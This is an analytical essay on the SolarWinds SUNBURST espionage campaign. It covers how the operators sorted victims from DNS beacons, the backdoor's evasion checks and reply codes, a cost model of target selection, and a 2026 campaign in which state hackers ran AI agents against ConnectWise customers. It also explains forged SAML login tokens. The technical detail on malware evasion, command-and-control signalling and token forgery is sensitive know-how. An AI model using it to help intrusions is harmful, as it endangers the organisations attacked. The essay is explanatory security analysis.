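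If Wales's 30% holds for the White House's total of about 109 victims, the operators compromised either about 0.4% or about 0.6% of the up to 18,000 exposed Orion customers. If that total covers the whole campaign, about 33 of the victims had no link to SolarWinds and 76 did, which gives the lower percentage. If it covers only Orion customers, all 109 count towards the share, which gives the higher one, and the whole campaign had about 156 victims, 47 of them without a link to SolarWinds.

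## How the operators chose their targets

Spies usually choose a target first and then look for a way in. If they want a certain ministry's email, they study its staff, send some of them forged messages and try something else if that fails. The SolarWinds operators sometimes worked like this, as when they broke into the same American think tank several times by different routes. With Orion, they had a way into thousands of organisations before they knew which ones, so *selection* here means choosing among organisations they could already reach.

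The operators presumably had some targets in mind before they planted the backdoor, since an intelligence service would already want to read a foreign ministry's mail.

The operators gained access first and chose their targets afterwards, which affected who became a victim. The SVR would probably not have spent months finding a way into Pima County, Arizona, but once the malware on the county's server had made contact, a closer look took little effort. Spies who pick a target first may fail to get in, but they seldom enter the wrong organisation by accident. The SolarWinds operators were choosing from a list of unfamiliar computer names, which made it easy to confuse one organisation with another, and they apparently did.

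### What an infected server reported

The SUNBURST backdoor ruled out some servers itself. *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, 2021), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists five checks that SUNBURST made before it contacted the operators. It had to be running inside the expected Orion program, and its file had to be at least 12 days old. The server had to belong to a Windows domain, a group of computers that an organisation manages together under a name its administrators choose. SUNBURST also exited if the operators had already switched it off or if it had no internet connection.

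The backdoor ruled out servers with certain domain names, including any that contained "test" or "solarwinds". *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, FireEye's fuller account of the backdoor, suggests that these were SolarWinds' own internal domains, where a developer might have noticed something odd (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020).

SUNBURST then looked for security software. If it found certain programs, such as the network-analysis tool Wireshark or the security product Tanium, it exited and tried again later. A customer that always ran one of these on its Orion server would never have come to the operators' attention this way, however interesting it was. SUNBURST tried to disable some other products, including Microsoft Defender, and carried on.

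A server that passed all these checks reported to the operators through DNS lookups. SUNBURST hid the report in made-up names within a domain called avsvmcloud, and the operators ran the DNS server responsible for that domain. Symantec's *SolarWinds*, a post on the backdoor's communications, points out that the infected server never had to contact the operators' server directly, because ordinary DNS servers passed the lookup along.

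Each lookup contained an identifier for the infected server, so the operators could tell which lookups came from the same server. The first lookup also contained the server's internal domain name, or as much of it as would fit. According to Symantec, the limit was 14 characters, and SUNBURST split longer names across more than one lookup.

*A quirk in the SUNBURST DGA algorithm* (2020) describes how analysts at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, decoded published lookups and found names that broke off near the end, along with scraps such as "com" or a single letter. The pieces puzzled researchers at first, but the analysts worked out that the scraps were the missing endings and that the identifiers showed which pieces went together. Symantec thinks the operators sent the start of the name first so they could quickly sort the infected servers and concentrate on the organisations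 they wanted.

Later lookups included the time to the nearest half hour and could also include the status of security products. Symantec lists six products whose status SUNBURST could report: CrowdStrike, Carbon Black, FireEye, ESET, F-Secure and Microsoft Defender.

The operators had little other information for choosing targets. Netresec thinks they may also have seen the victims' public internet addresses. They had no description of the organisations or their networks' contents, apart from any hint in the domain name.

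### What the replies meant

SUNBURST compared each IP address it received in reply with a built-in list of address ranges, and the matching range determined what it did next. It never contacted the addresses themselves. A later Symantec post, also titled *SolarWinds*, notes that the operators chose ranges belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, possibly to make detection less likely.

For selection, these were the important replies:

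- *Continue* kept the backdoor reporting. Addresses beginning with 8.18.144 or 8.18.145, among others, had this meaning. It was the default reply, which Netresec takes to mean that the operators had not yet decided.
- *Stop* shut the backdoor down and recorded this in an Orion settings file, so that it would not start reporting again. Addresses beginning with 20.140 or 20.141 did this.
- *Advance* moved the backdoor to its second stage. Addresses beginning with 184.72 or 184.73 did this. The backdoor then waited only one to three minutes before its next lookup, and the operators could answer that one with the name of a second command server.

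A backdoor that had not received the advance reply would treat the name of a second server as an error and ignore it. The operators could give detailed orders only through that second server, such as telling the backdoor to describe the machine and its user, list files and running programs, or save and start a new program. Eckels and colleagues believe that sending victims to separate servers helped the operators keep their intrusions apart and left less shared equipment for investigators to find.

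Early accounts confused *continue* with *advance*. In *Robust Indicators of Compromise for SUNBURST*, Netresec complains about sensational stories that listed many companies as singled out by the hackers when those companies had only received the default reply. SUNBURST also sent reports on security products, which other people took as a sign of selection. Netresec found from the backdoor's code that SUNBURST sent these reports before the operators decided whether to activate it.

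### A customer the operators turned down

A post on SolarWinds' customer forum contained a real log of one infected server's lookups and the replies. Netresec decoded it:

| Time (UTC), July 2020 | Report in the lookup | Address in the reply | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July, 00:03 | Internal domain name: omeros.local | 8.18.145.139 | Continue, wait about an hour |
| 4 July, 01:08 | Carbon Black is running | 8.18.145.62 | Continue, wait a day |
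| 5 July, 01:15 | Nothing new | 8.18.144.150 | Continue, wait a day |
| 6 July, 02:42 | Nothing new | 8.18.145.151 | Continue, wait a day |
| 7 July, 03:52 | Nothing new | 20.140.84.127 | Stop |

The last number in each *continue* address set the waiting time. SUNBURST combined it with 84, or 0x54 in the base-16 notation that programmers use, by means of an operation called AND. This compares two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. In the second reply the last number was 62:

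```
62         = 00111110
84  (0x54) = 01010100
AND        = 00010100 = 20 (0x14)
```

In SUNBURST's table of waiting times, 0x14 stands for a random wait of 1,440 to 1,560 minutes, or about one day. The next lookup came 1,447 minutes later. The first reply had ended in 139, which in binary has no 1s in common with 84, so the result was 0. That stands for a wait of 30 to 120 minutes, and the server reported again after 65 minutes.

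Since 84 has three 1s in binary, the AND can give only eight results, which stand for waits of about an hour, four hours, eight hours, a day, three days, a week, two weeks and a month. The other five binary digits don't affect the result, which is why 62, 150 and 151 all meant a day. This let the operators vary the addresses without changing the instruction.

The operators had this customer's whole internal domain name after the first lookup, but they kept the server reporting for another three days before they shut the backdoor down. The log doesn't include their reason. They may have wanted to avoid Carbon Black, which was running on the server, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

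### What an advance looked like

Netresec gives a second exchange, which it calls "improvised", to show how a customer moved to the next stage. Netresec had very few lookups and replies from selected customers, so it combined several people's data to illustrate what the traffic might have looked like.

In the example, from Pima County on 11 June 2020, the county's internal domain name arrives in two pieces, "central.pima.g" and "ov". The operators reply with *continue* four times, asking for waits of one hour and then eight hours. At 22:35 they send the IP address 184.72.181.52, which means *advance*. Two minutes later the county's server makes another lookup and receives the name of a second command server, deftsecurity.

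The ending is better supported than the rest. One of the county's lookups that FireEye published led to the same second server, and Netresec dated the lookup to 22:30 that evening. SUNBURST recorded time in half-hour steps, so a lookup made at 22:37 would be recorded as 22:30.

The two exchanges are much alike until the last replies. In both, the server sends its name and then little else, while the operators instruct it to keep waiting. If the reconstruction is roughly right, an administrator at the county could not have told from the log on the afternoon of 11 June whether the operators would break in or lose interest.

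### The window and door maker

In May 2020, a server in the domain WincoreWindows.local sent the domain's name to the operators in two pieces, "WincoreW" and "indows.local", according to Netresec's decoded records. The first piece was shorter than usual, probably because the name contains capital letters. Cloudflare found that SUNBURST used a different encoding for names containing anything other than lower-case letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. On 22 May the server reported that it had found none of the listed security products. By 26 May it was in the second stage and requesting the name of another command server.

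The server belonged to the window and door maker that Netresec believes the operators mistook for Microsoft. The name could belong to a team working on the core of Windows.

Another server, in a domain called wctc.msft, reported on 20 June. It made two routine lookups over the next two days, and by 23 June the operators had advanced it as well. Netresec thought this domain name also sounded like Microsoft, whose stock-market symbol is MSFT, but did not identify the owner. Microsoft has since said it was among the organisations hit, so Netresec assumes the operators eventually found a backdoored server there.

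The records show that the operators advanced both servers, but not why. The remarks in Netresec's table of events about what the operators were thinking are its own commentary. Netresec also infers that they dropped the window maker when they discovered the mistake. The public data include only one second-stage lookup from the window maker's server, but the data are incomplete.

The operators may have suspected that WincoreWindows.local didn't belong to Microsoft and checked anyway. They could also have wanted something from the window maker itself, but I can't find any sign of this in the published evidence, and Netresec's explanation is much easier to believe.

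Before advancing the backdoor, the operators could not find out directly from a server who owned it. They could have searched the web for the name, which might have led them to the manufacturer. Otherwise, they had to advance the backdoor and look around to learn more. An advance was therefore a decision to take a closer look, sometimes based on a few letters, and some of the organisations they selected were probably never of interest to Russian intelligence.

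The operators may have made another mistake of this kind. The earliest second-stage lookup in Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* dates from 14 May 2020 and came from a domain called nsanet.local. Netresec notes that this was not the NSA. It doesn't say the operators thought it was, but the name could easily have misled them.

It is uncertain how the operators chose which victims to advance, as Sandin and Wise, of the network-security company Infoblox, wrote in an early advisory. The dated cases offer a small clue. The window maker's server was in the second stage four days after its report on security products, wctc.msft was there within three days of its first report, and the customer in the July log received its *stop* after just over three days. These delays would fit a person reviewing a list of new names every few days, but a program with a built-in delay could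 also have produced them. A program that searched for the word "windows" would also have picked the window maker.

### Who was on the list

Nine of the 23 internal network names that Netresec found in the second stage appear to belong to technology and communications companies. Three appear to belong to the computer security companies Qualys, Fidelis and Palo Alto Networks, two to the network equipment maker Cisco, and one each to the software company SAS, the satellite operator Viasat, the computer accessory maker Logitech, and the cable television and internet provider Cox.

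Seven names appear to belong to public bodies. Six are American, including those of Pima County, Virginia's State Corporation Commission and a US Army network. The seventh matches the web address of the Single Resolution Board, the European Union agency that deals with failing banks.

One name appears to belong to the oil company Chevron. The remaining six are the window maker, wctc.msft, nsanet.local and three that are hard to place (fox.local, los.local and phpds.org). All nine names that Netresec marks as confirmed belong to technology and communications companies or public bodies.

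The list is a poor guide to the proportions of different kinds of target because the DNS records behind it are incomplete. The federal government is almost absent from it, although the operators broke into nine federal agencies. Netresec notes that the US Department of Energy and the federal courts announced that the intruders had tried to use the backdoor against them, but neither is recognisable among the 23 names. The list is better evidence of the range of targets. A closer look took the operators little effort, and they considered both a county government and a maker of computer mice worth one.

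Netresec's dated table also suggests that the operators kept selecting new victims for months after they began working inside networks. Microsoft estimated that this work probably began in May, after the operators had spent "a month or so" selecting victims and preparing their tools. The table contains lookups from 28 infected servers, two of which Netresec could not link to a name. Eight of the servers first appear in the second stage in May, 11 in June, seven in July, and one each in August and September.

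The September case was Palo Alto Networks, where the backdoor had entered its second stage by 29 September. The company's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said it had blocked an attempt to download Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that intruders often misuse, onto one of its Orion servers. The company thought the attempt was an isolated incident until the SolarWinds compromise became public in December. By his account, the operators selected the company but got no further than this attempt.

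### Giving up a foothold

The *stop* reply is surprising at first. The operators had worked hard to get a backdoor onto the customer's server, and a customer of no interest in July might have become interesting in November. SUNBURST had a setting that would have kept the foothold by having the backdoor report once a month, but the operators sent the July customer a *stop* reply instead.

A *stop* was meant to be permanent. The backdoor stayed on the disk, but according to Eckels and colleagues it might never run again unless something changed the settings file. The operators could not change the file through a backdoor that had stopped contacting them. Pearce notes that a later Orion patch could accidentally overwrite the file, and the backdoor might then start reporting again.

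The operators were therefore willing to give up access they could have kept, and since they advanced so few backdoors, they may well have abandoned most of the rest. But nobody has published a count of how many backdoors received a *stop* and how many were still on *continue* when the campaign became public.

Cloudflare's records of lookups don't settle whether the operators were shutting backdoors down. Balachandran Tadeusz and Kipp report in *Trend data on the SolarWinds Orion compromise* that activity rose strongly over the summer and levelled off in September, and that new names within the operators' domain appeared more slowly from October. Each name included the time, so a working backdoor kept producing new ones, and shutting backdoors down would have caused such a slowdown. Long waiting times or customers replacing the tampered version of Orion would have had a similar effect. Lookups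 were still arriving in November, so some backdoors still worked.

A *stop* does not always mean that the operators had rejected a customer. SUNBURST also shut down if the reply contained a private address, the kind that organisations use only inside their own networks. Symantec thinks this was a way to avoid test labs. Eckels and colleagues say the operators may also have used the command when they had finished with a victim. They warn investigators that a disabled backdoor does not prove that the intruders never went further.

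## Patience, and why so few victims were pursued

The operators worked for more than a year to get the footholds that they later gave up with *stop* replies. Writers often call them patient. *Patience* here means accepting delay to lower the risk of discovery. Slowness alone doesn't qualify, since intruders may be slow because the work is difficult, they have other jobs, or nobody is hurrying them.

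### How long each step took

SolarWinds' first public timeline, from January 2021, dated the intruders' entry to September 2019. By May 2021 the company had found evidence that they entered in about January 2019 or earlier. Accounts that still use the September date make the intruders look much faster than they were, because they leave only weeks between the entry and the test.

| From | To | Interval |
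|---|---|---|
| Earliest known access, about January 2019 | Test code in Orion, October 2019 | At least 9 months |
| Test code in Orion, October 2019 | Timestamp in SUNSPOT, 20 February 2020 | About 4 months |
| Timestamp in SUNSPOT, 20 February 2020 | Signature on a backdoored file, 24 March 2020 | 33 days |
| Signature on a backdoored file, 24 March 2020 | Earliest known second-stage lookup, 14 May 2020 | 51 days |
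| Earliest known second-stage lookup, 14 May 2020 | SolarWinds' letter to customers, 13 December 2020 | 213 days |

An intruder's *dwell time* is the time between first access and discovery. At SolarWinds it was about 23 months, or 15 by the old entry date. No customer could have had the backdoor before late March 2020, so the operators had at most about nine months inside any network they entered through Orion.

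Some of the delays gained the operators nothing except secrecy. SUNBURST waited until its file was at least 12 days old before contacting anyone. The October test gave the operators no known access to any customer. They probably also cleaned up SUNBURST's source code before loading it into SUNSPOT. According to CrowdStrike, the code had no developer comments and only generic variable names, much like code recovered from a compiled program. A SolarWinds programmer who found it would have learned little about who wrote it.

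Other delays look more like ordinary work than patience. The intruders had to find the build server and learn how SolarWinds made Orion before they could write SUNSPOT, which could easily have taken much of 2019. They also had to wait for SolarWinds to build and release the updates.

Habit may also explain some of the delay. SolarWinds points out that intruders often stay in a target's systems for months or years. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, is slow because it inherited the NSA's intelligence culture, in which operations take months or years, and not because the technology requires it. If the SVR has a similar culture, some of the delay would have occurred in any of its operations. The intervals in the table are therefore an upper limit on how patient the operators were.

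### Warnings that came to nothing

Despite the operators' precautions, some organizations noticed signs of the intrusion before FireEye's investigation. The Justice Department had found a break-in that led its investigators to Orion, and Palo Alto Networks had blocked a suspicious download on one of its Orion servers. Two customers had also asked SolarWinds for help with problems that may have involved the backdoor. One of them may have been the Justice Department, so there were three or four warnings in all.

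Each of these organisations saw only a small part of the campaign, and none realised that someone had tampered with Orion's updates. SolarWinds was best placed to compare reports from different customers, but its engineers were looking for a coding error. The waiting probably also helped the attackers, because an administrator who sees odd traffic in June is less likely to connect it with an update installed in April.

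The operators had selected the Justice Department, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye as targets to pursue. The thousands of backdoors that the operators left waiting or shut down caused no publicly known alarm, unless one of the support cases came from a customer with one of these backdoors. An intruder who downloads tools, logs in with stolen passwords and copies files gives defenders much more to notice than a backdoor that sends an occasional DNS lookup. So the risk of discovery probably came mostly from the roughly one hundred victims that the operators pursued.

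### Four explanations for the small number

The SVR may have had *limited interest* in most of SolarWinds' customers. If so, the operators would have dropped an organisation once they saw it was useless, and would not have pursued many more victims even if hacking them had taken no resources and carried no risk. The window and door maker fits this explanation if Netresec is right that the operators mistook it for Microsoft and lost interest when they realised.

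Limited interest would explain why the operators ignored small local firms, but it is less convincing for the large companies and public bodies that they also ignored. They thought Pima County's government and a maker of computer mice were worth a closer look, and many of the thousands of other organisations that had installed the update must have been at least as interesting as Pima County. The operators also knew too little about most customers to be sure those customers were useless. They may have had a customer list, since SolarWinds found that they had moved a file that possibly contained data from its customer portal, whose databases held customers' names and the internet addresses from which they had downloaded software. With that list, the operators could probably have identified the window maker without entering its network, so their apparent mistake suggests that they either didn't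 have the list or didn't use it.

Another possibility is *limited staff*. Someone had to explore each victim's network, steal credentials, find the useful documents and read them, often in a foreign language. A team too small to do this for every victim at once would leave some backdoors unused until it had finished with earlier victims.

Netresec's dated lookups partly fit the idea that the operators were short of staff. Of the 28 servers it found in the second stage, 26 first appeared there between May and July, and only two later. The operators may have had as many victims as they could handle by the end of July. But they may also have been running out of new victims, because SolarWinds released no new tampered updates after June and most of the customers who installed one had probably done so within weeks. The *stop* replies are harder to explain by a staff shortage, since a short-staffed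 team had good reason to keep its unused backdoors for later. Nobody outside the SVR knows how many people it assigned to the campaign.

A third explanation is that the operators feared exposing the whole operation. All the backdoors first contacted the same internet domain, and anyone who identified the backdoor on one network could tell everyone else what to look for. This happened in December 2020, and within days defenders were disconnecting Orion and blocking the domain. Operators who feared this outcome would have been cautious at every stage, even if that meant losing access, and would have shut down backdoors they did not need.

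The operators seem to have accepted extra work and fewer victims to lower the risk of detection. SUNSPOT skipped a build if the source file had changed, even though this risked missing a release. SUNBURST exited when it found certain analysis tools, regardless of who owned the server. The operators also gave victims separate command servers, and they sent *stop* replies to the malware on a customer's network, giving up access they could have kept.

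The main evidence against this explanation is that the operators also pursued security companies. These were among the organisations most likely to detect the intrusion, and one of them did. If the operators had put secrecy above everything else, they would have avoided FireEye and Palo Alto Networks, so they must have thought some victims were worth a considerable risk.

Finally, the SVR may have chosen restraint. Russian officials may have wanted to stay within what other governments tolerate as ordinary spying, though lawyers disagree about what that includes. A restrained service would have avoided causing damage even where it could have done so without risk to itself, and would have tried to spare bystanders.

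There is no public sign that the operators damaged any customer's systems. This fits restraint and fear of exposure equally well, since spies who want to stay hidden also avoid damage. The two explanations differ most in how the operators would behave after discovery. Once the backdoor was public, operators who had held back only out of fear had little left to protect and would be expected to take whatever they could, while restrained operators would not. Microsoft took control of the domain on 14 December, the day after SolarWinds' letter, which left the operators little time to act either way. Restraint also fits badly with sending a backdoor to thousands of uninvolved organisations and leaving it on their disks after a *stop*.

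The evidence favours fear of exposure, the only one of the four explanations that accounts for both the elaborate concealment and the *stop* replies. The operators must also have passed over many customers because they had little interest in them. A shortage of staff is quite possible but has little direct support, and restraint has even less. These conclusions are all inferred from the operators' behaviour, without any account from the operators themselves.

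### Speed, intensity and control

There is a more general argument that hackers who depend on secrecy have to give something up for it. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, published it in 2021. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly getting into an adversary's system and using it against its owner. He argues that this involves a trade-off between three things:

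- *Speed* is the time an operation needs, from its start until it has an effect.
- *Intensity* combines how severely an operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- *Control* is how far the attackers control the system they have entered and the effects they produce through it.

Improving one of these tends to make the other two worse. A team in a hurry has less time to study a system, so it is more likely to make mistakes or do less than it intended. A team that attacks many systems at once can't watch all of them closely.

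Attackers accept these drawbacks because discovery is so damaging to them. As Maschmeyer explains in a summary for Lawfare, a victim who finds the intruders can stop them fairly easily by cancelling the stolen credentials, fixing the flaws and removing the malicious programs.

The SolarWinds campaign looks like a clear case of this trade-off. The operators needed about 16 months to get from their earliest known access to their first known selected customer, and they pursued only about a hundred organisations. In return they had a lot of control, since they could decide case by case what each backdoor did next. Going through a vendor gave them access to thousands of networks at once, but they still faced the trade-off when they wanted to use that access.

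However, Maschmeyer developed the argument by studying operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage systems, and set aside the passive collection of information. His evidence comes from five major disruptive operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict. Spies also depend on secret access to other people's systems, so his argument about the drawbacks of such access should apply to them too. They may even need secrecy for longer than saboteurs, because they have to stay hidden for as long as they want to keep reading, not just until the damage is done.

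Jason Healey (2022) objected to the conclusion that these trade-offs limit the usefulness of cyber operations, arguing that it ignores several key factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that such operations can be used in many situations, but held that they tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Peacetime espionage is seldom urgent, so the SVR could tolerate a year's delay, unlike an army that needs to black out a city before an attack.

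### A simple rule

The explanations can be combined in one rule. The operators should pursue a victim if

*V* > *L* + *q* × *A*

where *V* is the value of the victim, *L* is the cost of the labour, *q* is the added chance of discovery and *A* is the value of all the other access that discovery would destroy. Limited interest means that *V* is low for most customers. Limited staff means that *L* is high, and fear of exposure means that *q* × *A* is high. Restraint would be a further cost on the right-hand side.

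The numbers in this table are invented:

| Victim | *V* | *L* | *q* | *A* | *L* + *q* × *A* | Pursue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | 500 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 110 | Yes |
| Mid-sized manufacturer | 60 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 110 | No |
| Security company, early in the campaign | 300 | 10 | 5% | 10,000 | 510 | No |
| Security company, late in the campaign | 300 | 10 | 5% | 3,000 | 160 | Yes |

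The manufacturer is worth six times the labour of pursuing it, but the operators should leave it alone because a 1% chance of losing everything else is an expected loss of 100. The security company becomes worth pursuing late in the campaign because by then the operators have copied most of what they wanted from other victims and have less to lose.

This might explain why the operators went after Palo Alto Networks as late as September, but it can't fully explain why they pursued security companies. Netresec's list also includes Qualys and Fidelis. Only one server besides Palo Alto's appears for the first time after July, so at least one of these two companies was in the second stage by the end of that month. The operators may have valued security companies very highly, or they may have underestimated the danger.

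The rule also applies separately to the decision to look more closely at a victim. Suppose that advancing a backdoor takes labour worth 1 and adds a 0.05% chance of discovery. With *A* at 10,000, the expected loss from discovery is 5, which brings the total to 6. If the operators thought there was a 2% chance that WincoreWindows.local belonged to Microsoft, and access to Microsoft was worth 1,000 to them, the expected value of looking was 20. Under these assumptions, it made sense to advance the backdoor even though the domain probably belonged to some other organisation, such as a window maker.

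The real value of *q* is unknown. One of roughly a hundred victims exposed the operation, which would suggest a *q* of about 1%. At that rate, and if the risks are independent, the operators would have had a 37% chance of pursuing 100 victims without exposure, but only about a 0.004% chance with 1,000. A single discovery is very weak evidence for any rate, and the rate would be lower for small companies, which have few people watching their networks. The calculation still illustrates how quickly a small risk adds up when one discovery ends the operation for all victims.

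Criminals often have less reason to be selective. A ransomware gang encrypts its victims' files and demands money to unlock them, so the victims learn of the break-in anyway. In 2021 the REvil gang attacked through a remote management tool made by the software company Kaseya. The Record reports that it first compromised 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and then hit around 1,500 businesses further down the chain. The gang had little future access to protect, so *A* was close to zero, and the gang had no reason to be selective as long as each extra victim took little effort to attack.

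### What changes when AI agents do the work

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. If they can do much of an intruder's work, *L* falls. How much this matters depends on what was holding the intruders back. The next table compares two invented intelligence services, each considering a victim of ordinary risk:

| Service | *L* | *q* × *A* | Least value worth pursuing | The same with a tenth of the labour |
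|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited mainly by staff | 100 | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| Limited mainly by fear of exposure | 10 | 100 | 110 | 101 |

Today both services would pursue the ministry and ignore the manufacturer, so an outsider could not tell them apart by counting their victims. With agents, the service limited by staff would also pursue the manufacturer, and probably many organisations like it, while the other service would hardly change.

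If fear of exposure was the main limit on the SolarWinds operators, cheap labour would not have led them to pursue thousands of victims. This assumes that agents leave *q* and *A* unchanged, which may be wrong.

Caution also takes work. Attackers have to rent and set up command servers for different victims, keep them separate, and study each network well enough to blend in. If agents did these jobs competently, *q* would fall along with *L*, but clumsy agents would raise *q*. An agent that does something conspicuous in one network could expose the operation in all the others. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* reported that attackers were only beginning to experiment with agents, and that "reliability and operational risk" limited their use.

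Speed could also reduce *A*. Attackers lose so much from discovery because it lets defenders close every route the attackers share. If agents can create a new, separate way into each victim's systems within hours, closing the shared route no longer removes the intruders, so they lose less from discovery.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

A campaign in which AI agents did much of the work became public in October 2026. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, its name for a hacking group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*.

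From September the group used ARTEX, a freely available framework for penetration testing, in which testers normally attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes a post in which Microsoft's researchers explain that ARTEX works with any AI model and that its agents can run a whole test with little human help. The group targeted hundreds of organisations in industries from aerospace to law.

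Between 10 and 14 October, the group used password spraying, in which attackers try likely passwords on many accounts. It targeted 327 accounts in eight organisations and made more than 151,000 login attempts, none of which succeeded. Almost 98% of the attempts ran into account lockouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

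The group had more success through a trusted vendor. ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other businesses' IT. Its Cloud Backup service connected to customers' Microsoft 365 systems through applications the customers had already approved. Each application identified itself with its own credentials, so no employee had to log in. Storm-0940 obtained some of these credentials, though it is not known how, and on 15 October began using them to enter customers' systems. It abused the vendor's own access without tampering with any product.

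The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 *tenants*, the separate areas that Microsoft's cloud keeps for each customer. Microsoft has not said how many tenants the group compromised, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* rightly treats attempted access, successful sign-in, privileged access and theft as separate outcomes. The security company Huntress counted almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address, and sign-ins succeeded in more than 300 of them.

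Microsoft's much-quoted figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute probably refers to the failed password spraying, which peaked at that rate. Microsoft applies the figure to the 2,250 tenants in a statement quoted by Kapko, but Tom's Hardware reports that the agents made just over 200 sign-ins to tenants in just under four minutes, or somewhat more than 50 a minute.

Most of the group's targeting across the wider campaign failed, but the group gained lasting, high-privilege access at many organisations. In multiple cases this took less than three hours from the first targeting, according to Microsoft, as reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026).

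Unlike the SolarWinds operators, the agents went through ConnectWise's customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress took as a sign of a script working from a list. Apparently nobody had ranked the customers by interest first. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity the same day, found the misuse of its applications' credentials on 17 October and shut down the affected services. The SolarWinds operators kept their backdoor secret for almost nine months after the first tampered file.

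The difference in selection may be smaller than it looks, though, because Storm-0940 may have tried every customer and then been selective about what to do next. A scripted sign-in is more like a SUNBURST backdoor's first contact than a break-in by the operators. Microsoft found further activity in "multiple" customers' systems but has not said how many, or how the group or its agents chose them.

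The campaign is only weak evidence that the extra labour agents provide has made state hackers less selective, because Storm-0940 differs from the SVR in more than its tools. A group that makes 151,000 failed login attempts in a few days isn't trying very hard to stay hidden, and it may have cared little about exposure before it had any agents. It also had less to protect. ConnectWise could cancel the stolen credentials at any time, so it made sense to use them quickly on everyone. The group would have behaved this way if agents had freed it from a shortage of staff, but also if it had never worried about discovery.

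The campaign is better evidence that speed can make discovery less damaging to an operation. In one tenant, Huntress saw an application give itself the highest administrator role. The intruders also planted credentials that would not expire until 2028. Disabling the ConnectWise application does not remove such credentials, so each customer has to find and delete them. The SolarWinds operators had also obtained credentials that could outlast their access through Orion, but over months and in far fewer networks. If agents can do the same in hundreds of tenants before a vendor reacts, an operation can be discovered within two days and still keep some of its access. How much access Storm-0940 kept is not public.

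A fairer test would compare the same hackers before and after they started using agents. That may become possible, because Microsoft has named five other groups, including Salt Typhoon, that abused ARTEX to speed up work they already did. If those groups now pursue many more victims per campaign than before, a shortage of labour probably limited them earlier.

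## What the operators took, and why technology firms were among the victims

The operators worked largely by hand inside their victims' networks. FireEye told the US securities regulator in a December 2020 filing that the intrusions did not spread by themselves and that each needed "meticulous planning and manual interaction" (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2020). The operators mostly wanted email and documents. From technology companies they also took source code, security tools and a certificate that let them into other companies' mail systems.

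### From the Orion server to the mailboxes

The operators used SUNBURST mainly for initial access. Organisations do not keep their letters and plans on their Orion servers, so the operators then moved to the machines and accounts that held what they wanted.

FireEye's chief executive told Congress that the operators had tailored their capabilities to his company and their other victims (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, 2021). They also used as little malware as they could. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password needs no malware on that employee's computer, and the login looks ordinary in the records.

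FireEye caught the operators at this stage. Its employees needed a code from a phone as well as a password to log in, and in late November 2020 an alert showed that one employee's account had registered a second phone. This happens often when a popular new model comes out, but FireEye checked and found that the employee hadn't registered one. More than 100 of its staff worked on the investigation. They exhausted nearly every other lead before they took apart the Orion software on FireEye's server and found the backdoor. SUNBURST's precautions had kept it hidden at FireEye until the phone registration prompted this investigation.

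The most detailed public figures for a single victim, the American IT services company Unisys, come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In October 2024, the SEC penalised Unisys and three other technology companies for misleading investors about their SolarWinds break-ins. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from Recent SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions*, the SEC found that Unisys knew of at least seven network logins and 34 cloud accounts that had been compromised. The intruders connected to its network repeatedly, transferred at least 23 gigabytes, and could read shared files and the mailboxes of senior IT staff.

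The law firm's summary dates this activity from January to December 2020 and attributes it to the Orion compromise, but customers could not download the backdoor before late March. Either the operators first got into Unisys some other way, or the summary's dates are imprecise.

Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures* reports that the intruders reached at least 145 files in the cloud storage of Avaya, which makes business telephone systems, although Avaya had told investors only about a "limited number" of emails. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* quotes a finding that the intruder in one company's network went unmonitored for several months, installed and removed software, and tried to move to other machines.

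Nobody has published a total for what the operators took. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said in February 2021 that any files or emails on a compromised network "were likely to be compromised", according to the White House transcript. Victims could sensibly assume this when deciding what to protect, but it probably overstates what happened. Mandia said the intruders at FireEye went after particular people and information "as if following collection requirements", meaning a list of what their superiors wanted to know, and he saw no sign of "fishing expeditions".

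### How to forge a login

Many victims kept their email in Microsoft's cloud, outside the network that Orion monitored. Herr and colleagues write that in nearly every case the operators moved through a victim's systems by abusing Microsoft's identity products, which control who can log in to what. Their methods included using stolen passwords and forging the proof of a login.

A large organisation often runs its own login server and arranges for a cloud service to accept that server's decisions. An employee who opens her mail then goes through these steps:

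1. The cloud service redirects her to her employer's login server.
2. The login server checks her password and, if the employer requires it, a code from her phone.
3. The login server issues a *token*, a short file that contains her name and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret key.
4. The cloud service checks the signature with the matching public key and opens her mailbox. It never receives her password.

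An intruder who copies the secret key can skip the first two steps. He writes a token with any employee's name in it, signs it and sends it to the cloud service, which accepts it because the signature is valid. A stronger password or a second phone doesn't protect the employee, because only the login server checks those and the intruder never contacts it. Specialists call these SAML attacks, after the standard format for such tokens.

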